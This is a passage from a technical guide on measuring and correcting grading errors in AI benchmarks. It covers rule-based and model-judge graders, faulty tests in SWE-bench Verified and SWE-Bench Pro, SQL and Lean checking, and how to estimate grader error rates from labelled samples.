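The size of the error also depends on the tested model. With the same error rates, the two-stage grader would give 33.4% to a model whose true score is 30%, which is 3.4 points too high, compared with 1.2 points for the stronger model. The measured gap between the models would then be 37.8 points instead of 40. With the rules alone or the judge alone, the gap would be 36 points.

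The example assumes that the judge is as accurate on the 370 remaining responses as on the full set. It may do worse on them, because the rules have already accepted the easy matches. A judge that accepted all 630 easy correct answers but only 35 of the 70 difficult ones would have a sensitivity of 95% on the full set and 50% in the second stage. The two-stage grader would then also give a score of 68.0%, with the same 50 errors as the judge alone. In that case, using the rules first would make grading cheaper but no more accurate.

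Huang and colleagues found that this drop can be large on MATH. The third column of the table below gives the share of correct answers missed by Math-Verify that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Sensitivity on all responses | Sensitivity on answers Math-Verify missed | Sensitivity of Math-Verify and judge together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.4% | 43% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 78.0% | 51% | 97.6% |
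| xVerify-3B (trained) | 98.8% | 92% | 99.6% |
| general-verifier (trained) | 98.3% | 93% | 99.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B accepted 95.4% of all correct answers but only 43% of those that Math-Verify had missed. The trained graders' acceptance rates fell much less. The figures in the third column come from fewer than 100 responses, so small differences between them mean little, but a drop from 95% to 43% is too large to be chance.

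The table also shows why a judge shouldn't always replace the rules. By itself, the small DeepSeek model rejected 22% of correct answers, including many that Math-Verify could match. Huang and colleagues found that small judges can overthink simple cases. Running Math-Verify first removed most of these errors.

An evaluator who plans to use a judge in the second stage should therefore measure its error rates on responses the rules have rejected. Reading some of the answers the judge newly accepts also helps. In the worked example, about 18% of these are wrong (15 of 81.5), although almost 98% of all accepted answers are correct.

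The judge will accept fewer wrong answers if it grades only the answers that the rules left unresolved. Suppose the rules can show that 200 of the 300 wrong answers differ from the reference. The judge then grades only 100 wrong answers and accepts five of them. The score becomes 70.2%, with an average of 8.5 grading errors. This works only if the rules never reject a correct answer.

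## Programs, patches and proofs with more than one correct form

A grader can use computer algebra or a model judge to compare short answers, but two correct programs may have no lines in common. One program might sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and another by sorting each half and merging the results. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. Evaluators therefore run the program and check what it does. For database queries they compare the tables that the queries return, and for formal proofs they use software that checks every step.

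### How tests reject correct programs and accept wrong ones

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Suppose the task is "Write a function `mean(values)` that returns the average of a list of numbers and raises an error if the list is empty." Program A is correct:

```python
def mean(values):
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("no values given")
    return sum(values) / len(values)
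```

Program B is wrong, because it averages only the first and last numbers:

```python
def mean(values):
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("empty list")
    return (values[0] + values[-1]) / 2
```

| Test | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| `mean([2, 4])` returns 3 | passes | passes |
| `mean([1, 2, 3])` returns 2 | passes | passes |
| An empty list gives the message "empty list" | fails | passes |

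With these three tests, the grader rejects the correct program and accepts the wrong one. The test of the error message is too strict, because the task requires only an error. The other two tests miss program B's mistake, because the first and last numbers of an evenly spaced list have the same average as the whole list. Adding `mean([1, 2, 6])` would expose it, because program B returns 3.5 instead of 3.

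Tests can also depend on a name that the task never mentions. If the reference solution uses a helper function called `total` and the test file imports it, a correct program that doesn't define `total` fails every test in that file, because the import fails before any test runs.

The grader should test exactly the property that the task asks for. Any extra requirement can make it reject correct answers, and it can accept incorrect ones if a requirement is missing. This also applies to queries and proofs.

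Sparse tests have inflated scores on well-known benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of HumanEval's tests lowered pass rates by up to 19–29%. But extra tests can be too strict. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, 15.3% of one group of programs passed the original tests but failed an extended set. Only about half of such programs were wrong.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

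SWE-bench measures whether models can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs hidden tests from the developers' own fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others, called regression tests, check that the rest of the software still works.

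Grading with these tests is risky because the developers wrote them to check one particular fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained after this review.

The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they found. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

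| Main fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 |

One narrow test is for pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint to use type hints in its diagrams, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. A patch that produces the right diagrams without a function of that name fails.

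The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, where the developers' fix solved three separate problems with one function. The tests cover all three problems, but the task describes only one, so models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. Evaluators can repair a narrow test by loosening it, and a wide test by removing the extra checks or adding the missing requirements to the task.

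*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that OpenAI selected hard tasks for the audit, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 tasks, 362 of which OpenAI did not audit.

Narrow tests can also favour models that were trained on the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that had not memorised it could write an equally good patch and fail, so memorisation can affect the ranking. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

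### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

- AI agents inspected each task's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
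- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises these results as about 30%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find faults in the other 445.

The faults fell into four main groups: overly strict tests, prompts that leave out requirements, tests that check too little, and misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one misleading prompt, which specified one space when the hidden test required two. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents for 4.1%.

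The 30% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of tasks that are broken, not the share of correct patches that the benchmark rejects. The highest score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, but OpenAI estimated that only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the model with that score must have passed some broken ones. Perhaps weak tests accepted an incomplete patch, or the model guessed or remembered an unstated detail.

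*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, had already found serious faults in a random sample of 100 tasks, examined with help from the model Claude. It found many lenient tests. One task required developers to let users register without an email address, but every relevant test still supplied one. The post also describes a test that requires wrong behaviour, for an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. 3 is not in the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]`, but the test passes only if the operator returns false, because the benchmark had copied the test from a version of the software with a bug.

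OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, so in the February audit it was correcting its own benchmark. There is less sign of a response from the makers of SWE-Bench Pro. A comment on the independent audit describes another review of the full benchmark, which found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. Its author raised the problem in the benchmark's public repository and received no reply. Other researchers have since revised 102 of the tasks, including 75 with overly narrow tests, and released the result as SWE-Bench Pro Verified.

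Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings without labels for individual tasks. Other evaluators therefore can't check OpenAI's decisions or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed.

### How often tests are too strict

OpenAI's headline figures don't show how common overly strict tests are across a whole benchmark, because the February audit covered only hard tasks and the July figure combines several faults. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to measure overly strict tests separately by asking two model judges whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass the tests. The judges saw the task description and the tests, but not the reference fix, and a task's tests counted as too strict only if both judges rated them that way.

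In a held-out set, the judges flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had found too strict and 4% of those that appeared fine. They then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

The 35% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for all faults combined. One reason is that 143 of the 258 flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had only mild problems, such as a test that requires an exact message. The tasks with significant problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. The judges, unlike OpenAI's agents, also couldn't see the rest of the code, whose conventions might settle a detail that the description leaves open.

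To check the flags for SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests of 108 flagged tasks. They then re-scored 2,186 patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems. Each patch had failed the original tests for the issue but passed the regression tests. Of these patches, 61% passed the looser tests.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, including wrong ones. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had the model loosen tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong for the same reason.

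If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. These gains are upper limits, but they show that strict tests can affect the ranking of systems with similar scores.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) studied strict tests that depend on unstated names, file paths or values. On the SWE-Milestone benchmark, parts of the software whose tests needed an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts whose tests did not. Removing the affected tests left the ranking largely unchanged.

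Ding also examined four other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks had this problem when the descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries. Almost none did when someone had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. Writing the description and the tests together therefore seems to prevent most of these false rejections. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026) takes a similar approach for mobile apps. Its curators write tests that check what the user can see, however the code is structured, and keep only those that fail before the change and pass after it.

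### Patches that pass but break a requirement

The opposite error is harder to notice, because evaluators have little reason to examine a patch that passed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, audited 4,487 passing attempts from five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent split the task description into separate requirements, looked for ones that the patch might break, and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if it met three conditions:

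1. The reference solution passes the test, which helps to rule out wrong expectations.
2. The audited patch fails it.
3. A second agent confirms that the task description asks for the tested behaviour.

Checking a test against the reference solution is not enough to validate it, because the reference includes incidental choices, such as the wording of an error message. The reference would pass a test of that wording, but the test would wrongly reject other good patches. Running new tests on the reference still catches many mistakes in the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models wrongly rejected the reference patch.

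One faulty patch handled assignments to parts of a list, including assignments in reverse order. If `a` is `[1, 2, 3]`, the command `a[::-1] = a` should change it to `[3, 2, 1]`. The patch overwrote the list while still copying values from it, which gives `[1, 2, 1]`. The official tests missed the error because they always used two separate lists. Another task required one compressed file to be smaller than another. The patch for that task cut off the end of the file, which made it unreadable, but the official test checked only the file's length.

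| Benchmark | Passing attempts that broke a requirement | Score before the audit | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| All five benchmarks | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The DeepSWE result is notable because the benchmark's creators wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests copied from software projects. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents in June 2026.

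The exact percentages depend on the auditing method. Yao and colleagues also tried a reduced audit, which used fewer tests and reused them across attempts at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, the reduced audit rejected 1,863 attempts, while the full audit rejected 1,265. The full audit also rejected only about half of those 1,863 attempts. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions.

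The audited scores are not fully corrected either, because Yao and colleagues looked only for false acceptances. On SWE-bench Verified, their audit lowered the score by about six points, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise scores by up to 12 points. The two studies used different systems, so these changes can't be added together, but false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel in the total score.

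### Database queries

In some benchmarks, a model must turn a question into a query in SQL, the usual language for retrieving data from databases. Many queries can answer the same question, so the grader runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the tables they return.

Suppose a table called `results` contains students' names and scores, and the question is "Which students have the highest score?" These are the reference query and two wrong ones:

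- **Reference:** `SELECT name FROM results WHERE score = (SELECT MAX(score) FROM results)`
- **Query A:** `SELECT name FROM results ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1`
- **Query B:** `SELECT name FROM results WHERE score = 90`

Query A sorts the students by score and returns only the first, and query B returns everyone who scored 90. The table below shows their results on three small databases.

| Scores in the database | Reference | Query A | Query B |
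|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 90, Ben 85 | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ana 90, Ben 90 | Ana and Ben | only one of them | Ana and Ben |
| Ana 80, Ben 70 | Ana | Ana | nobody |

A grader that used only the first database would accept both wrong queries. Query A returns the wrong result on the database with a tie, and query B does so on the one with a top score of 80.

Random data may not include the cases that distinguish a wrong query from a correct one. For example, `>` and `>=` give different results only when the two scores being compared are equal, which happens about 1% of the time if the scores are random whole numbers from 0 to 100. Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein proposed a more targeted method in 2020. It generates many random databases and makes small changes to the reference query, such as replacing `>` with `>=`. It then keeps a small set of databases on which the changed queries give different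 results from the reference. These databases are more likely to expose realistic mistakes.

Returning the same results on several databases doesn't prove that two queries are equivalent, and no algorithm can decide equivalence for all SQL queries. The test databases also have to follow the rules of the real one. If no two students can have the same score, query A is correct, and a test database with a tie would make the grader wrongly reject it. The grader should compare the order of the rows only if the question asks for sorted results.

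Testing on more databases doesn't help when the reference query is wrong, because each added database gives the grader another chance to reject a correct query. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of such questions.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. Lean, a widely used proof language and checker, accepts any valid proof of a given statement, however different it is from the reference proof, so the grader doesn't need to compare the two.

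Lean can't determine whether the formal statement has the same meaning as the original problem. Suppose the problem is to prove that $x + 1/x \ge 2$ for every positive real number $x$. Someone could translate it into any of these statements:

| Formal statement | Effect on grading |
|---|---|
| For every real $x > 0$, $x + 1/x \ge 2$ | Lean accepts valid proofs of the intended result |
| For every real $x$, $x + 1/x \ge 2$ | The statement is false at $x = -1$, so no proof can pass |
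| For every real $x$ with $x > 0$ and $x < 0$, $x + 1/x \ge 2$ | No number meets both conditions, so a trivial proof passes |

Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five formal benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which the auditors confirmed with mechanical proofs. The errors included missing conditions that made a problem impossible and contradictory conditions that made it trivial. The risk of such errors is greater when a model translates the answers automatically. In one system that did this before proving them, only 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

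If an expert has already written a faithful formal statement, the evaluator can test whether a new translation is equivalent to it. One method is to have an automatic prover try to derive each statement from the other, with Lean checking both proofs. Let $P$ be the correct statement above, and let $Q$ be the statement that $x^2 + 1 \ge 2x$ for every real $x > 0$. Because $x$ is positive, we can multiply the inequality in $P$ by $x$ to get $Q$ and divide the inequality in $Q$ by $x$ to get $P$, so the statements are equivalent.

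This method has a loophole, because any two true theorems imply each other in formal logic. Let $R$ be the trivial statement in the last row of the table. A strong prover can derive $P$ from $R$ by proving $P$ without using $R$. It can derive $R$ from $P$ just as easily, so $P$ and $R$ would pass as equivalent even though $R$ makes the problem trivial.

To reduce this risk, the evaluator can restrict the prover to a few simple steps that turn one statement into the other. The prover may then miss some equivalent statements, so if it finds no proof, a person should compare the statements before the evaluator rejects the translation.

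### Written proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. A person or a model judge then has to grade the proof and distinguish real gaps in the argument from harmless differences in presentation.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this task with 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. Experts marked each proof as valid or invalid and distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation.

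| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues classified 94 of these rejections as over-strict. The model often treated equivalent formulations, harmless notation choices or omitted routine steps as serious errors. For example, some textbooks use $\subset$ for any subset, while others use it only for subsets smaller than the whole set. A proof that consistently follows either convention can be valid, but a judge that applies the other convention may wrongly reject it.

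GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 invalid proofs. In 74 of these it missed a reasoning error, such as an unjustified step, and in 25 it missed a structural error, such as an incomplete argument. A judge can therefore be too strict about presentation and too lenient about logic, so a general instruction to be stricter or more lenient could reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The instructions should instead state which differences are harmless and which gaps make a proof invalid.

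Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge on expert marks. It gives eight verdicts on each proof and passes the proof only if all eight are positive. On 94 held-out proofs, requiring all eight raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If each verdict had independently accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, only about 19% would have passed all eight. The much smaller drop suggests the judge usually makes the same mistake each time it reads a proof, so rerunning it can't replace a check by a person or a different model.

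## Testing a grader before using it

An evaluator can test a grader by giving it cases whose correct grades are already known. A program can generate thousands of these cases from the reference answers, and the results show which forms of answer the grader grades incorrectly. A person has to read real responses to find out how often those forms occur.

### Constructed tests

The simplest way to test a grader is to submit each reference answer as if it were a response. A grader can fail even this test. Xin cites a Hugging Face guide in which one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers.

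The evaluator then rewrites the reference answers in ways that keep their meaning and counts the rejections. Other rewrites change the meaning, and for those the evaluator counts the acceptances. Nobody has to label the cases, because the rewriting rule determines the correct mark. For the series problem, whose answer is 4/243, the tests could include these:

| Constructed response | Correct mark | Fault it can expose |
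|---|---|---|
| `\dfrac{4}{243}` | accept | the parser doesn't know the command |
| `4/243.` | accept | the full stop counts as part of the answer |
| `12/729` | accept | the grader compares only text |
| `4/242` | reject | the tolerance is too loose |
| `not 4/243` | reject | the grader searches for the reference answer anywhere |
| `4/243 or 4/81` | reject | the grader reads only the first value |
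| an empty answer | reject | the grader accepts by default |

*Scientific Agents* (2026) used negated answers, hedged guesses and out-of-range numbers to test its rule-based grader for a biology benchmark. With all the stricter rules on, the grader rejected 31 of the constructed wrong answers and accepted 16 of 17 correct ones. It rejected the other correct answer because it read only the first number.

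The rules a grader uses to rewrite answers can also be wrong. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two people checked 200 constructed cases without seeing the expected marks and found that about 98% of those marks were right and four were wrong. The grader also made four errors, accepting two wrong answers and rejecting two correct ones. Its errors mostly involved numerical tolerance and geometric equivalence, so these are good places to start checking the rules.

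The tests are worth rerunning whenever the software changes. The grader in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) will not run if it is not working properly, so a fault does not cause it to mark answers wrong. A separate script checks that two equivalent forms still match and that a stored set of responses still scores 82.94%.

### Xin's audit of four rule-based graders

In September 2026, Xin published a large test of this kind, covering four graders. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one that reads LaTeX (the default) and one that reads only plain expressions. The third was a text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth was a cascade that compares answers as text, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, then as expressions with SymPy.

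Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Most of the answers came from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000 because too few of the existing answers were sets or intervals.

| Grader | Accepted, of the forms it claims to handle | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
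| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100.0% | 41.7% |

The headline scores range from 53.8% to 95.2%. They leave out forms that a grader doesn't claim to handle, so the text normaliser loses no points for rejecting every rewritten set. The last column, calculated from Xin's supplementary results, counts every equivalent rewrite, and there the cascade is slightly ahead. The cascade also leads by 88.3% to 87.8% without the generated answers, although Xin writes that the order stays the same.

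The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer. When it failed, it returned no verdict, usually because it couldn't parse the answer. A benchmark would normally count a missing verdict as wrong, so the model loses the mark with either grader, but fixing the cascade takes a better parser, while fixing the text normaliser takes a better comparison. The two graders failed on almost the same answers, and Xin's figures imply that the text normaliser rejected every rewrite on which the cascade returned no verdict.

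Missing verdicts can also make a grader look better than it is. If a grader crashes on every wrong answer in a group, it accepts none of them, so a count that ignores the crashes shows no errors. The evaluator should therefore report both the grader's error rates and how often it returned a verdict.

Adding a full stop to `\frac{1}{2}` made both configurations of Math-Verify reject it. Changes to spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text, not difficult mathematics. But half of the equivalent rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, which inflates their share of the failures. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of these spacing and punctuation rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets. The sets caused few failures because there were only 634 of them.

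### The off-by-one error

Xin also changed whole-number answers by one, which always makes them wrong. The cascade accepts some of them because its relative tolerance allows a larger difference when the reference answer is larger. When the reference is 1,000, the allowed difference is 0.1, so the cascade rejects 1,001. When the reference is 10,000, the allowed difference is exactly 1, so it accepts 10,001. In general, it accepts an answer that is off by $k$ whenever the reference is at least $10{,}000k$, so for a reference of 250,000 it would accept any whole number within 25.

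The test results followed this pattern. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was larger. The other three graders accepted no off-by-one answers.

The cascade's average false acceptance rate on this test was 16.0%, but that figure depends entirely on how many large answers the test contained. The error would never occur on the AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, but the cascade would accept every off-by-one answer on a set of counting problems with answers in the millions. An evaluator should therefore break down error rates by answer type and size, since an average can hide a fault like this one.

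### Why real responses can reverse the order

The text normaliser scored well above Math-Verify in Xin's headline results, but *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which compared several graders using real responses and human judgments, found Math-Verify more accurate. The original MATH grader, which compares normalised text, and the DeepScaleR project's grader both accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than Math-Verify did. Math-Verify also accepted far more answers than normalised text comparison did in Zhou's re-scoring.

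Much of the difference could come from how often each form appears. If $w_c$ is the share of correct answers written in form $c$, and $f_c$ is the share of those that the grader rejects, its overall false rejection rate is

$$F = \sum_c w_c f_c$$

Constructed tests measure $f_c$, but the person who designs the test chooses $w_c$. Suppose two graders, P and Q, face these forms:

| Form of correct answer | Rejected by P | Rejected by Q | Share of constructed tests | Share of real correct answers |
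|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop after the answer | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Terms in another order | 0% | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Same text as the reference | 0% | 0% | 45% | 79% |

On the constructed tests, P rejects 20% of the answers and Q rejects 5.5%. On real responses, P rejects 0.4% and Q rejects about 12%. A full stop often does no harm in real responses because the model writes it after the closing brace of the box, so the extractor leaves it out.

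A grader's results also depend on its configuration. Math-Verify's LaTeX and plain-expression configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites. For example, the LaTeX configuration accepted `\dfrac{1}{2}` for `\frac{1}{2}`, but the plain-expression configuration rejected it. A difference in configuration may also explain why Math-Verify failed on a similar pair in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*.

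The evaluator should test the exact version and settings of the grader that will produce the scores, and should place the constructed answers inside realistic responses. Xin's text normaliser accepted none of the boxed answers, because it is written for answers that another program has already extracted. This is harmless if an extractor runs first, but otherwise correct boxed answers would be rejected.

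### Constructed tests of a model judge

In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge, gpt-oss-20b, on 473 constructed cases, using the same prompt and software as in their actual scoring.

| Benchmark | Cases | Wrong or empty answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 159 | 2 | 0 |
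| MATH-500 | 114 | 1 | 0 |

In all three errors, the judge accepted an empty answer. It accepted 3% of the 100 empty answers in the tests, despite instructions to reject incomplete answers. The errors didn't affect the results, because the study's software automatically marks empty answers wrong. Any evaluator who uses a judge can add the same rule.

Judges can accept responses that contain almost nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the responses were only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted an average of 80.6% of them, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Tests of a judge should include an empty answer, a lone colon and a phrase such as "Thought process:".

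The judge's near-perfect results are less impressive than they look, because most of the cases were easy. Many were exact copies, option letters or clearly different answers. Only 14 of the MATH-500 cases tested a change of notation, and a judge that wrongly rejects 20% of such answers could still get all 14 right by luck.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's marks with simple matching rules on 105 real answers to GPQA questions. The rules worked on 72 of these, and the judge's marks matched the rules' results every time. The other 33 answers were in the model's own words, and nobody checked the judge's marks on them. Answers like these are the reason to use a judge, so a person should read them first.

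### Labelling a sample of real responses

False acceptances are all among the responses that the grader accepted, and false rejections are all among those it rejected. The evaluator should therefore sample the two groups separately. Suppose a rule-based grader has marked 10,000 responses and accepted 6,500. Because rule-based graders mostly err by rejecting, the evaluator labels more of the rejected responses:

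| Grader's mark | Responses | Labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,500 | 100 | 2 | 130 |
| Rejected | 3,500 | 200 | 30 | 525 |

The grader accepted an estimated 6,370 correct answers and rejected 525, so its sensitivity is 6,370/6,895, or 92.4%. Its specificity is 2,975/3,105, or 95.8%. Each labelled response has to count in proportion to the size of its group, because pooling the 300 labels would make the sensitivity appear to be only 77% (98 of 128 correct answers accepted).

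The term "false rejection rate" can also mean two things. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) defines it as the share of rejected responses that are correct, which is 15% in this example. It can also mean the share of correct responses that are rejected (one minus sensitivity), which is 7.6% here and is the figure needed to adjust a score.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. The Wilson interval works well for error rates, including low ones:

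$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of labels, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the rejected responses, $\hat{p} = 30/200 = 0.15$. The formula gives $(0.1596 \pm 0.0504)/1.0192$, or 10.7% to 20.6%. The grader has therefore probably rejected between 375 and 720 correct answers.

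The next table shows how the interval narrows with more labels.

| Labels | 95% interval if 10% are errors | Upper limit if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 1.9% |
| 400 | 7.4% to 13.3% | 1.0% |

Fifty labels from each group are enough to reveal a badly broken grader. Measuring a moderate error rate takes a few hundred, and halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labels.

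The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so labeling only one response per question is best. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which grading failures on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, 400 labels spread evenly over 50 questions provide about as much information as $400/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) \approx 85$ independent labels.

The labellers shouldn't see the grader's marks, and a second person should label at least part of the sample independently. For *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), two people labelled the same 120 answers. They agreed on 80.0% at first, because one of them had used the value stored with the question to label 24 answers that read "unknown". Reviewing those labels raised agreement to 95.8%. Without a second labeller, the mistaken labels would have looked like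 errors by the grader.

The protocol in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* fixes the judge's prompt and settings, the responses, and the sampling plan before anyone looks at a label. A second person labels 180 of the 600 sampled responses. If the evaluator changes the grader after seeing the labels, testing it on the same labels will make the new version look better than it is, so a fair test needs a fresh sample.

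### Where two graders disagree

When two graders give opposite marks to the same response, one of them must be wrong. Reading 100 disagreements therefore reveals 100 grading errors. The grader in the example above made about 655 errors in 10,000 responses, so reading 100 responses at random would reveal only six or seven.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, chose between Math-Verify and the model o3 as a judge by checking responses on which the two disagreed. Their benchmark has answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They sampled 100 responses that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people labelled each response, and the team kept the 168 that both labelled the same way. o3 was right on 94.05% of these.

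Math-Verify rejected some correct answers and also accepted wrong ones. The people judged 93 of the 168 answers to be wrong, and o3 made only ten errors, so Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. A rule-based grader that rarely accepts wrong numbers may therefore accept wrong answers more often when they are complicated expressions.

o3's 94.05% accuracy was measured only on responses where the graders disagreed, so it doesn't represent accuracy on the whole benchmark. The sample contains equal numbers of the two kinds of disagreement, however common each was, and leaves out the 32 cases that the labellers couldn't settle, which were probably the hardest.

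Disagreements between two graders can't reveal errors that both make. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) deals with this by shuffling a random sample of 100 cases together with a set of suspicious ones. The labellers don't know why each case was included. The random sample can be used to estimate the error rates, and the suspicious cases help explain the errors.

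In a two-stage grader, the judge grades only the answers that the rules rejected, so the results can't show where the judge would have rejected an answer that the rules accepted. In *StudyBench* (2026), the rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, and the judge accepted another 1,753. The paper reports perfect precision for the rules, but only because it assumes the judge would have accepted all 739. An evaluator can test that assumption by having the judge grade a sample of those 739 answers.

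For a small benchmark, it may be practical to read every disagreement between two graders. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent mathematics competitions, reviews every case where its rule-based parser and a model judge disagree, and updates the parser when necessary. Its software also flags suspiciously short responses and those where the extractor missed a correct answer that appears in the working.

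### Wrong reference answers and faulty questions

Reading a disagreement may show that neither grader is at fault. The evaluator should solve the question independently, or find someone who can, and then decide what went wrong:

| What is wrong | How to tell | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | it doesn't satisfy the question | leave the mark as wrong |
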